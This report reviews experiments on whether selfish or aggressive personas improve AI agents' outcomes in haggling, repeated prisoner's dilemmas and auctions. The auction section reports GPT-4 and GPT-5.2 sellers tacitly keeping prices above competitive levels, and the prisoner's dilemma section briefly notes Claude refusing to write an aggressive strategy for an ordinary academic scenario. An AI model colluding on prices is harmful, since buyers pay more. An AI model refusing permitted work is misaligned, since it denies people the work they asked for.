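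Anthropic reports that Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one market, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65 in another. This is apparently the cowboy's bike. If so, Haiku conceded much more than Opus did to the same sob story.

### Opus against Haiku

Anthropic could measure the effect of the model far better than the effect of aggression, because it assigned the models at random and many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Opus users completed about 2.07 more deals each than Haiku users (p = 0.001). On the 44 items that Opus sold in one of these markets and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011).

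A broader comparison of all 782 deals accounted for the item sold and each side's model. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). Anthropic warns that these figures may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades, since the agents chose whom to deal with. The advantage was most visible when Opus dealt with Haiku. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though these averages cover different goods. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports wide differences in negotiating skill between AI agents.

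Anthropic concludes that the model "mattered much more" than the instructions. There is good evidence that the model mattered, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than the instructions, because a significant effect and an insignificant one may not differ significantly. For sellers, the gap between the $2.68 effect of Opus and the $0.95 effect of aggressive instructions is $1.73, with a margin of error of about $3, assuming the second figure is in dollars. For buyers, the gap is about $3, with a margin of error of more than $4.

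The two estimates for the chance of selling an item are almost the same. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it (p = 0.057) and 5.2 points more likely if its owner had asked for aggression. The p-values differ so much mainly because the estimate for aggression is about half as precise. Anthropic could make that estimate more precise by assigning aggression the way it assigned the models, adding the instruction to a random half of the prompts in one market and to the other half in the next.

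Participants barely noticed which model they had. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people can't tell that a weaker model has cost them money, they probably can't tell whether an aggressive persona has earned them any. An owner who enjoys reading aggressive transcripts could easily keep using a persona that doesn't improve the price.

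The setting may also have limited how much aggressive bargaining could gain. The volunteers were colleagues trading mostly cheap things, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Every counterpart was also a Claude model, so the results may not carry over to a market where agents from several companies bargain over expensive goods.

### When people write the whole strategy

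Anthropic notes that its finding is "somewhat in tension" with an experiment in which people's prompts mattered a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents haggling over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. If the agents didn't agree, both sides got nothing.

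Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in varied situations, and showed examples of good and bad ones. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents averaged $2,000 would earn $2. Because the bonus gave everyone the same goal, differences in the results shouldn't come from differences in what people wanted.

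The researchers then matched each person's agents with many other people's. Another group of participants haggled over the same car themselves, in real time.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that agents running on the same model got results that were, if anything, more spread out than those of people who bargained for themselves. Some variation would have appeared even with identical prompts, but the results also depended systematically on who had written the prompt. The prompt writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. The text of the prompts, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, accounted for 63%. Imas and colleagues call a person's ability to get an agent to pursue their goal "machine fluency", and found that it varied considerably.

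eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives further details of the study. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers built from persona prompts, so it has a commercial interest in prompts being powerful. By its account, 299 people wrote instructions and 304 bargained for themselves. About 35% of the human deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. It also reports that women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained in person, but that their selling agents did better than men's.

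These results don't show that ruthless prompts win, because a playbook can specify an opening price, a schedule of concessions and a point at which to walk away, and any of these could help predict the outcome. Prompts could matter a great deal even if aggression, coded as yes or no, made no difference on average. Suppose half of the aggressive sellers write "open at $22,000 and come down slowly" and earn $2,600, while the other half write "never back down", lose many deals and earn $1,400. Their average is $2,000, the same as for mild sellers who split the surplus evenly. A comparison like Anthropic's would find no effect of aggression, even though earnings differed by $1,200 between the two aggressive prompts.

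The car experiment was also more likely to detect an effect. Its participants had practice runs and a bonus that depended on the price, while Anthropic's volunteers spoke to Claude for a few minutes and never saw a trial negotiation. Everyone in the car experiment bargained over the same $4,000, whereas Anthropic had to estimate the effect of aggression from the prices of goods as different as rubies, paintings and stuffed animals.

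The two studies' results also differ on whether better models help. Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference", while Opus clearly beat Haiku in Anthropic's market. A detailed playbook for negotiating over a single car leaves the model little to work out. Anthropic's agents had to find trading partners, judge what a broken bicycle was worth and decide which of several hundred listings to pursue, mostly without instructions. That gives a stronger model more chances to do better.

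## Selfish and aggressive players in the prisoner's dilemma

A hard bargainer risks losing the deal, whereas a player who defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma mainly risks retaliation, since the opponent may defect for the rest of the game. The payoffs are fixed and known, so the losses from ruthlessness are easier to calculate than they were in Anthropic's negotiations over snowboards and bicycles.

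### Beating the opponent and earning the most

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a selfish persona gains by defecting. But always defecting can be a poor strategy when the same two players meet repeatedly. The table shows total payoffs over ten rounds, with the player's own total first and the opponent's second. It uses the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 from the start of the report.

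| Player's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 14 to 9 | 50 to 0 | 10 to 10 |
| Constant cooperation | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 0 to 50 |
| Cooperation, then defection in the last round | 32 to 27 | 32 to 27 | 1 to 46 |

As in the earlier six-round example, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, and the best response to a constant cooperator is to defect throughout. If every opponent is one of these two types, more than half must be constant cooperators for constant defection to earn more on average than cooperating until the last round.

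Constant defection does beat tit-for-tat, by 14 to 9, while constant cooperation only ties. The two players score the same in any round where they make the same move, and differ by 5 in any round where only one cooperates. Therefore

$$\text{own total} - \text{opponent's total} = 5 \times (\text{opponent's cooperations} - \text{own cooperations}).$$

A player who always defects never finishes behind its opponent. Constant defection is therefore a safe strategy for a player told not to be beaten, but often a poor one for a player told to earn as much as possible.

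A player who wants the most points also has to find out which strategy its opponent is using, because tit-for-tat and a constant cooperator behave identically until the player defects. It could test the opponent by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the opponent retaliates, the player can keep cooperating until the last round, defect then and finish with 31 points, one below the maximum. If the opponent doesn't retaliate, the player can defect in the remaining eight rounds and finish with 48. The test is risky because the opponent might be playing grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. In that case the player would finish with 13.

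A skilled selfish player would often cooperate, perhaps after testing the other player early on. A persona prompt that only calls for selfishness leaves the model to work out this strategy itself.

### Ruthless characters in GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell tested whether three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 would play in keeping with such characters. Each player faced four kinds of partner for six rounds: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Mutual cooperation paid \$5 each and mutual defection \$3 each, while a lone defector got \$7 and the cooperator nothing. The researchers wrote three versions of each character and varied details such as option names and capitalization. This variation matters because a prompt's format can change how a model plays, as Ye and colleagues found.

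The competitive characters mostly wanted to beat other people. One had a "desire to win at any cost" and another wanted to "outperform" their rivals. The selfish characters mostly wanted gains for themselves, such as "personal profit". Under the rules, everyone's goal was to earn as much money as possible, which could conflict with the competitive characters' aim of beating others.

The table shows average cooperation, from 0 to 1, in the prisoner's dilemma and in the dictator game, where the partner makes no decision.

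| Character | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The prompts moved play in the expected directions. In the dictator game, the ruthless characters were almost perfectly selfish, whereas self-interested prompts had little effect on the small model that Sun and Zhang steered through its activations. In the repeated game, even the competitive players cooperated in about a third of rounds. Phelps and Russell had expected them to behave roughly like constant defectors, and the selfish players to cooperate even less. The selfish players cooperated more than the competitive ones, which makes sense if they were trying to earn money, since cooperation can raise a player's own earnings but can't put that player ahead of the other.

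There is less evidence that the selfish players used cooperation well. A player trying to earn the most money should cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against the two partners who never change their behavior. In the November 2023 version of the model, the partner's strategy had no significant effect on how often selfish players cooperated. In the two earlier versions, they cooperated more with cooperative partners, including the constant cooperator, than with uncooperative ones. Each cooperative move against the constant cooperator earned them \$2 less than defecting would have.

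Phelps and Russell measured how often players cooperated, which doesn't determine how much they earned. With the study's payoffs, constant defection would earn \$42 against the constant cooperator, \$22 against ordinary tit-for-tat and \$18 against each of the other two partners, an average of \$25. Constant cooperation would average \$21.25. A player who knew each partner's strategy could average \$29.75. The competitive players may therefore have earned more than the altruistic ones against this mix of partners, even if they played badly against tit-for-tat.

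### Selfish characters who mostly cooperate

Leon and colleagues used a version of the game in which players talk before each choice. "Split" means cooperate and "Steal" means defect, with the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Four small open models took the roles of 20 characters in 160 sessions of 15 rounds each. They played in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no character or strategy in its prompt.

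Each character's description gives a life story rather than an objective, and some descriptions mix the two aims. Pedro, a car salesman, always thinks of his own gain but is also used to making more from a deal than the customer does. Marta trains to win and always wants to be ahead.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%, so both must have stolen in at least 15%. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, split in every round of most sessions, so their characters can't have made much difference to their moves.

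Leon and colleagues report outcomes for groups of personas rather than total payoffs for each one, but the game's payoffs show what a selfish character needs in order to gain. Compared with a round in which both players split, a player earns 2 more by exploiting the other, 2 less when both steal, and 3 less when exploited. A character that would otherwise have had steady cooperation therefore gains only if the extra it earns by exploiting the opponent exceeds its combined losses from mutual steals and from being exploited.

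The self-interested group, which included Pedro, exploited GPT-4.1 mini more than the kind characters did. But the group also had more mutual steals, and GPT-4.1 mini exploited its members slightly more often. Across the whole study, mutual steals outnumbered successful exploitation, so there is no sign that stealing generally benefited players.

The grouping also makes ruthless characters hard to isolate. Leon and colleagues sorted personas by personality trait, and they put Marta in the "Principled" group with a nurse and a loyal schoolteacher because she is disciplined. The "Analytical" group exploited the opponent most, but it had only two members, a detached rationalist and a young man who loves risk. The study had no sessions without a persona, so it can't show whether Pedro did better or worse than the plain model.

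### Aggressive strategies written in advance

The clearest evidence on payoffs comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research found that models choosing one move at a time could miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Willis and colleagues instead had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a complete strategy in words, which GPT-4o then turned into a Python program.

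Each model wrote 25 strategies, as programs, for every combination of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three prompt styles. The styles were a direct request, a request followed by self-critique, and a request set in a real-world scenario without the language of game theory. Within each model and prompt style, every strategy then played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

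The table shows average payoffs per round for the direct request. Each row is a player and each column its opponent.

| Player | Aggressive opponent | Cooperative opponent | Neutral opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Claude, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Claude, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
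| Claude, neutral | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. Over 1,000 rounds, the aggressive player finished about 540 points ahead of its opponent, but about 900 points behind what a neutral player would have earned against the same opponent. These payoffs and the cooperation rates that Willis and colleagues report imply that both players defected in about half the rounds, and that the aggressive player exploited its opponent in only about a quarter of all rounds.

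Claude's aggressive strategies earned still less and hardly outscored their opponents, leading cooperative ones by only 1.42 to 1.41. A player told to be "aggressive" could aim for either a high score or a lead over the opponent, and the two models seem to have interpreted the game differently. Claude, unlike GPT-4o, often wrote strategies that compared its running total with the opponent's.

Aggression did help against other aggressive players. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other, whereas a neutral strategy would have earned 1.55 against them. A player choosing between the two attitudes would do better with aggression only if at least about three quarters of its opponents were aggressive.

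**Self-critique**, in which the model listed weaknesses in its strategy and rewrote it, raised the aggressive scores considerably. Against cooperative opponents, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies rose from 2.09 to 2.57 and Claude's from 1.42 to 2.18. Willis and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's improvement to greater cooperation. Its cooperative opponents gained even more, rising from 1.55 to 2.53, so the aggressive player's lead almost disappeared. It still scored less than a neutral player would have. With self-critique, aggressive players no longer did better than cooperative ones even against aggressive opponents, scoring 2.20 to the cooperative players' 2.53.

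The real-world scenarios also helped. Aggressive strategies written by GPT-4o earned 2.29 against cooperative ones, and those written by Claude earned 2.24. One draft scenario involved academics who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the scenario was moved to commercial engineering.

Willis and colleagues also entered the three attitudes in a tournament with 11 standard human-written strategies, including tit-for-tat and random play, and repeated it 200 times. With the direct request, both models' cooperative and neutral strategies did well and their aggressive ones did poorly. Self-critique markedly improved GPT-4o's aggressive entry here too. The researchers point out that aggressive strategies might do better against different opponents, and this tournament did include many strategies that retaliate.

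In a further test, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, so players could not be sure that a defection was deliberate. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies lost their one advantage, earning 1.52 against aggressive opponents while cooperative strategies earned 1.69 against the same opponents. Cooperative players also earned less, because accidental defections set off retaliation. Two cooperative Claude strategies earned 2.07 a round, down from 2.99.

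### What happens when people copy the winners

If people see that aggressive agents do badly, they should stop using them. Willis and colleagues simulated this with populations of 12 players. Each player played all the others, and then a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random. Players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. They repeated this until all 12 players had the same attitude.

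When the population began with four players of each attitude and no moves were accidental, it became entirely aggressive in only 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt style. By chance alone, this would have happened in a third of runs.

When GPT-4o with the direct request started with eight aggressive players, however, the population became entirely aggressive in 66% of runs, almost exactly the aggressive players' starting share of 67%. This is because aggressive and neutral players in that starting population both average 1.94 against their 11 opponents. Other combinations became entirely aggressive less often, in 35% to 50% of runs.

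Accidental moves helped aggression survive. With these accidents, aggression took over in 15% to 37% of runs when the three attitudes started with equal shares. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents make deliberate aggression look like a mistake. Accidents also brought the attitudes' payoffs closer together, and if all three earn about the same, each should take over in about a third of runs from an equal start.

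Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. These are the average payoffs per round for the direct request without accidental moves:

| Model | Aggressive player | Its cooperative opponent | Each of two cooperative players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.893 | 1.890 | 2.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.244 | 1.239 | 3.000 |
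| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.400 | 2.397 | 2.998 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.079 | 1.074 | 3.000 |

The aggressive player finished slightly ahead with all four models. With GPT-5.4 Mini, its lead was 0.005 points per round, or 5 points over 1,000 rounds, which came from one extra successful defection. To get that lead, it gave up about 1,900 points that it could have earned through steady cooperation.

Self-critique again raised aggressive strategies' scores against cooperative opponents, though only slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 1.244 to 2.288, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the highest score, 2.820. For every model, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative opponents than that model's cooperative strategies earned against each other.

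Aggression came closest to being an advantage with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model wrote strategies for real-world scenarios, the aggressive ones beat the cooperative ones 1.796 to 0.985, and aggression was the better choice against an aggressive opponent. When most players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 65% of runs, and in 77% when moves could go wrong. But each model translated its own strategies into code, so part of the difference between models could come from how they programmed them.

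Aggression does badly in most of these matches because a cooperative player can retaliate against whoever cheated it. Retaliation is much harder in a large, anonymous group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied such groups with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models wrote strategies from "selfish" prompts, which put the player's own welfare first, or "collective" prompts, which put the group's first.

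In one of their games, each player has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. The fund doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among all players. Each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2/64 of a unit, about 0.03, from its own contribution. Players see how many others contributed in the previous round but not who they were.

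The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In groups of four, 40% of users still had collective prompts at the end, compared with 11% in groups of 64, where average earnings were only about 1.04 per round. Selfishness also took over in groups of 64 in the study's two other games, one about preventing a disaster and one about a shared resource that can run out. A selfish prompt can therefore be the better choice for each user in a large group, even though all of them would earn more if everyone cooperated. The study had no neutral prompt, so it doesn't show how much selfish players outperformed the plain models.

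### How much room a persona has

A persona can raise a model's payoff only if the model would otherwise earn less than it could. For example, a model that cooperates when partners change every round would earn more by defecting, because its partner can't retaliate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. A selfish persona would raise these models' payoffs if it made them defect against changing partners.

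*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models without a system prompt, and so without a persona. In most games, the models played ten rounds and knew when the game would end. Their opponents included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

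| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These percentages combine several versions of the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games, such as sharing a restaurant bill, and they average over all opponents. The larger models also played each game only once against each opponent. The percentages are therefore a better guide to a general tendency than to play in any one match.

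Claude Opus 4.6 rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but didn't change its play in the last round. Defecting in that round against tit-for-tat would earn it 2 more points. Defection would gain more against an opponent that always cooperates. Affonso reports that the larger Claude models cooperated with such opponents in every round, which earns 30 points over ten rounds of the standard game, while constant defection would earn 50. A selfish persona could help Claude here if it didn't also make Claude defect constantly against tit-for-tat, which would earn 16 points fewer than constant cooperation.

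Gemini 3 Pro already defected in the last round without a persona, so a selfish persona has less room to improve its score against tit-for-tat. Affonso describes the newer Gemini models as holding grudges, much like grim trigger, and Claude as closer to tit-for-tat. The low rates of cooperation after a defection can't distinguish the two strategies, because both respond to a defection by defecting. They differ once the opponent cooperates again, when tit-for-tat resumes cooperating and grim trigger does not. If Affonso is right about Gemini, an aggressive persona that opened with a test defection could lose Gemini's cooperation for the rest of the match.

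GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its opponent did. Playing that way against tit-for-tat would earn it about 14 of a possible 32 points. An aggressive persona could hardly make it defect more, but a cooperative one might double its score. Affonso registered tests with personality prompts but didn't run them at scale, so it is still unknown whether a cooperative persona would produce that gain.

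## Competitive bidders in auctions

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is clearly the aggressive move. In an auction, "be aggressive" could mean bidding high to win or bidding low to make more profit, and the model has to pick an interpretation if the prompt doesn't specify one.

GPT-4 seems to bid high. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 models bid against each other, and one planned to use "a more aggressive high bid" if it kept losing. In one auction where the winner paid its own bid, a model bid 86 for an item worth 86 to it and won but gained nothing. The next-highest bid was 56, so it could have won with 57 and gained 29.

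### Second-price auctions

Suppose an item is worth $v$ to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is $m$. In a second-price auction, the bidder pays $m$ if it wins and gains $v - m$, so its own bid determines only whether it wins. It does best to win when $m$ is below $v$ and to lose when $m$ is above $v$, and a bid of exactly $v$ achieves both.

As in the earlier example of an item worth 100, bidding higher than $v$ can only add wins at a loss, and bidding lower can only miss profitable purchases. This holds however many rivals there are and however they bid, as long as the bidder knows its own value for the item. A ruthless persona can therefore at best match the profit from bidding its true value.

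Small bidding errors barely reduce a bidder's profit. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a bid that misses the true value by $d$ lowers the average profit by $d^2/200$. A bidder with a value of 80 earns 32 on average by bidding 80, and 30 by bidding either 60 or 100. A miss of 5 lowers the average profit by only about 0.13, so a persona could change a model's bids noticeably with hardly any effect on its profit.

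In a second-price auction, a character who wants rivals to do badly has a reason to overbid. Suppose it values the item at 80. If a rival bids 95, bidding 90 instead of 80 makes that rival pay 90 instead of 80. The spiteful bidder gains no money from this, and would have lost 5 if the rival had bid 85.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidding one's full value earns nothing. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The opponent bids half its value, so its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. For a bidder with a value of 80, a bid $b$ of up to 50 earns an average of

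$$\frac{b}{50}(80-b).$$

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| 50 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The best bid is 40. On average, a greedy character who bids 30 earns 2 less than that bid would, and a character who hates losing and bids 70 earns 22 less. The opponent never bids more than 50, so the last 20 of the 70 bid doesn't raise the chance of winning.

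The best bid also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent who always bids 60, a bid of 40 earns nothing and a bid of 61 earns 19. A persona that always pushes bids in the same direction will therefore be wrong against some opponents, even if it suits others.

### How models bid without a character

Shah and colleagues gave their bidders names, such as Andy and Betty, but no personalities. Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority and invited the model to explore, including with "risky or aggressive options". The 2025 experiments covered first-price, second-price and third-price auctions, all-pay auctions (in which losers also pay their bids), auctions with a rising price, and a simplified eBay. In each of the four sealed-bid formats, three bidders played 15 rounds with new values each round. The researchers ran this five times, which produced 225 bids per format.

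In a first-price auction with three bidders, the theoretically optimal bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. GPT-4 generally bid more than that, and about 18% of its bids were at or above its value, where winning couldn't earn anything. In the second-price auction it tended to bid too low, with 66% of its bids below its value and only 12% above. People tend to bid too high in second-price auctions. In an earlier experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value.

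A later version of the study compared five models with people. The figures below show the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. In private-value auctions, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. In common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The common-value figures are based on a different benchmark, so they can't be compared with the private-value figures.

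| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

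In private-value auctions, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends, so a persona could hardly improve its bids. It still made large errors in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but bidders must estimate its value. The bidder with the highest estimate has usually overestimated and tends to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A persona intent on winning would presumably make this problem worse.

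The older models had more room to improve, but whether they should bid higher or lower depends on the auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) also found that models bid too low in second-price auctions. With values between 0 and 49, bids averaged 0.5 below the bidder's value for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.6 below for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.3 below for GPT-4o and 5.3 below for Gemma 3 27B. A competitive character that raised Gemma's bids slightly might bring them closer to its true value. The same character would probably hurt GPT-4 in a first-price auction, where its bids were already too high. Both predictions are based on how the models bid without personas, and neither study tested them.

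Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' bids with short plans they wrote before bidding. When the prompt laid out the possible outcomes of a bid, errors fell by roughly half, but the plans showed no matching gain in strategic understanding. Asking the models to consider the worst case changed what they wrote but did not detectably improve their bids. A persona could likewise make a model's plans sound shrewder without increasing its earnings.

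### The few tests of attitude and character

No study seems to have compared a model's auction profits with and without a selfish or cutthroat persona. The closest experiments varied other traits, such as the bidder's attitude to risk or its preferences in houses.

In second-price auctions, Shah and colleagues told GPT-4 to be more risk-neutral, that is, to judge gambles more by their average payoff. It almost stopped bidding above the item's value to it, but it still bid too low. Overall, its bids fit the ideal slightly worse, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect fit. Telling it that economists recommend bidding one's value raised the score to 0.95, while falsely telling it that they recommend bidding half that value lowered the score to −0.83. Claims about the right strategy, true or false, had a much larger effect than the instruction about risk.

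The wording of the goal may also matter. Shah and colleagues report that reminding models to maximize profit brought their bids closer to theory. When they ran single-round auctions and told the models to maximize expected profit, the models almost stopped bidding above their own values. The models' plans suggest that in longer games they had sometimes bid high to learn about their rivals or to seem unpredictable. But this test changed both the number of rounds and the goal, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

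Instructions about risk can also affect sellers. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models acting as sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price at which an auctioned item can sell. They set higher reserves when told to seek risk, but telling them to avoid risk made little difference. A higher reserve brings in more money if a bidder meets it and nothing if no one does, so higher reserves alone don't show that the sellers earned more.

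*HARBOR* (Jiang, Xiong and Liu, 2025) tested personas and measured profit, but its personas weren't ruthless. Three models with equal budgets bid openly on ten houses. Each persona was a type of buyer, such as a first-time buyer or someone moving to a smaller home, and preferred certain houses. All the bidders still aimed for profit, which the study expressed as a share of what a bidder would earn by winning every house at its starting price.

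The main bidder earned 34.6% without a persona and 31.8% with one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the persona led the bidder to favor houses that suited the persona over more profitable ones. However, the 3-point difference could easily be chance, because each experiment had only five runs. When all three bidders had different personas, the main bidder's two rivals earned 32.4% and 23.6%, a difference of almost 9 points, although neither had an obvious advantage.

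Sharing a persona reduced profit more. Average profit was 29.2% when all three bidders had different personas and 22.0% when they had the same one, because bidders with the same persona competed for the same houses.

Another of their experiments, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included a more ruthless tactic. The main bidder made a profit of 26.2% when it knew only its rivals' personas, and 35.8% when it also had a menu of six reasons to raise or quit. One option was to bid up a house that a rival wanted, to drain that rival's budget. This can be profitable when more houses are to come, unlike spiteful bidding in a single auction. But three of the other options were reasons to quit, so the improvement may have come from restraint as much as from aggression.

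### When gentler bidding pays everyone more

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested a much smaller change of wording. Two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. The item was always worth the same amount to both, and a coin toss settled ties. After each auction, the models were told whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win.

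All the prompts made long-run profit the top priority and allowed "risky or aggressive options", but they differed in one reminder. Half of the pairs were told that, when they won, "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits". The other half were told that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". Both reminders are true, and neither gives the model a persona. Each was used in 12 runs in March 2024.

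Models with the reminder about low bids often bid well below the item's value. On a scale where the item is worth 100, they earned an average of 11.5 each per auction. Models with the reminder about winning offered roughly the full value and earned 0.6. Since each auction has one winner, these profits imply that the average winning bid was about 77 in the first group and 99 in the second, so the seller received about 22 more per auction from the second group.

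To see why low bids are hard to sustain, suppose both bidders offer 60 for an item worth 100. Each wins half the time and earns 20 on average. Either could offer 61 instead, win for certain and earn 39. If the other responds with 62, and they continue in this way, the price approaches 100 and neither earns anything. In a single auction, bidding the full value is the equilibrium for this reason. (In the earlier example bidders could safely bid half their value because neither knew the other's.)

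When the same bidders meet repeatedly, a bidder who raises to 61 gains 19 once but may lose 20 in every later auction if the raise starts a bidding war. Two bidders who both hold back can therefore earn more than two who both bid aggressively, much as two cooperators do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Fish and colleagues found evidence of this kind of caution in their main experiment, in which two GPT-4 sellers set prices. When they replaced a seller's written plans with a warning to avoid price wars, the seller set higher prices. The sellers also tended to follow each other's price increases and cuts. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 sellers still kept prices above the competitive level, and their profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

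The auction experiment had no group without a reminder, so the reminder about low bids may have raised profits, the one about winning may have lowered them, or both. It also never matched a gentle bidder with an aggressive one. The pricing experiment included a similar pairing, between a seller whose prompt stressed profit and one told that undercutting a competitor sells more. The undercutting seller earned more. In the auctions, a bidder facing a rival who always offered 77 could win every time with 78 and earn 22, almost twice what the gentle bidders averaged. However, the gentler seller in the pricing experiment charged less against the undercutter than against a seller like itself, and a gentle bidder might also respond to an aggressive rival by raising its bids.

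## Training, planning and stronger models compared with personas

A ruthless persona may fail to raise a model's earnings because the model already earns about as much as the game allows, as GPT-4 did as a buyer in Bianchi and colleagues' haggling game. In other cases, researchers can test whether a model without a persona could have earned more by changing something else. Training, advice and planning steps have all raised earnings in some negotiations.

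### A buyer trained on its own results

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026) reports the largest gain. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the behavior from its better attempts more likely. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, as a buyer against a seller that ran on a copy without this training. The two haggled over 802 products from Amazon listings, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing.

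The buyer had a private budget $B$ and the seller a private cost $C$. After a sale at price $P$, the buyer's reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

When the budget was above the seller's cost, the buyer's score was its share of the surplus. It scored 1 if it paid only the seller's cost and 0 if it spent its whole budget. A negotiation without a deal also scored 0. Offering more than the budget or breaking the message format ended the negotiation with a score of −1. When the cost was above the budget, any deal scored below zero, so the buyer's best choice was to walk away.

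The researchers also report a bargained ratio, $(B-P)/(B-C)$, which they define over completed deals only.

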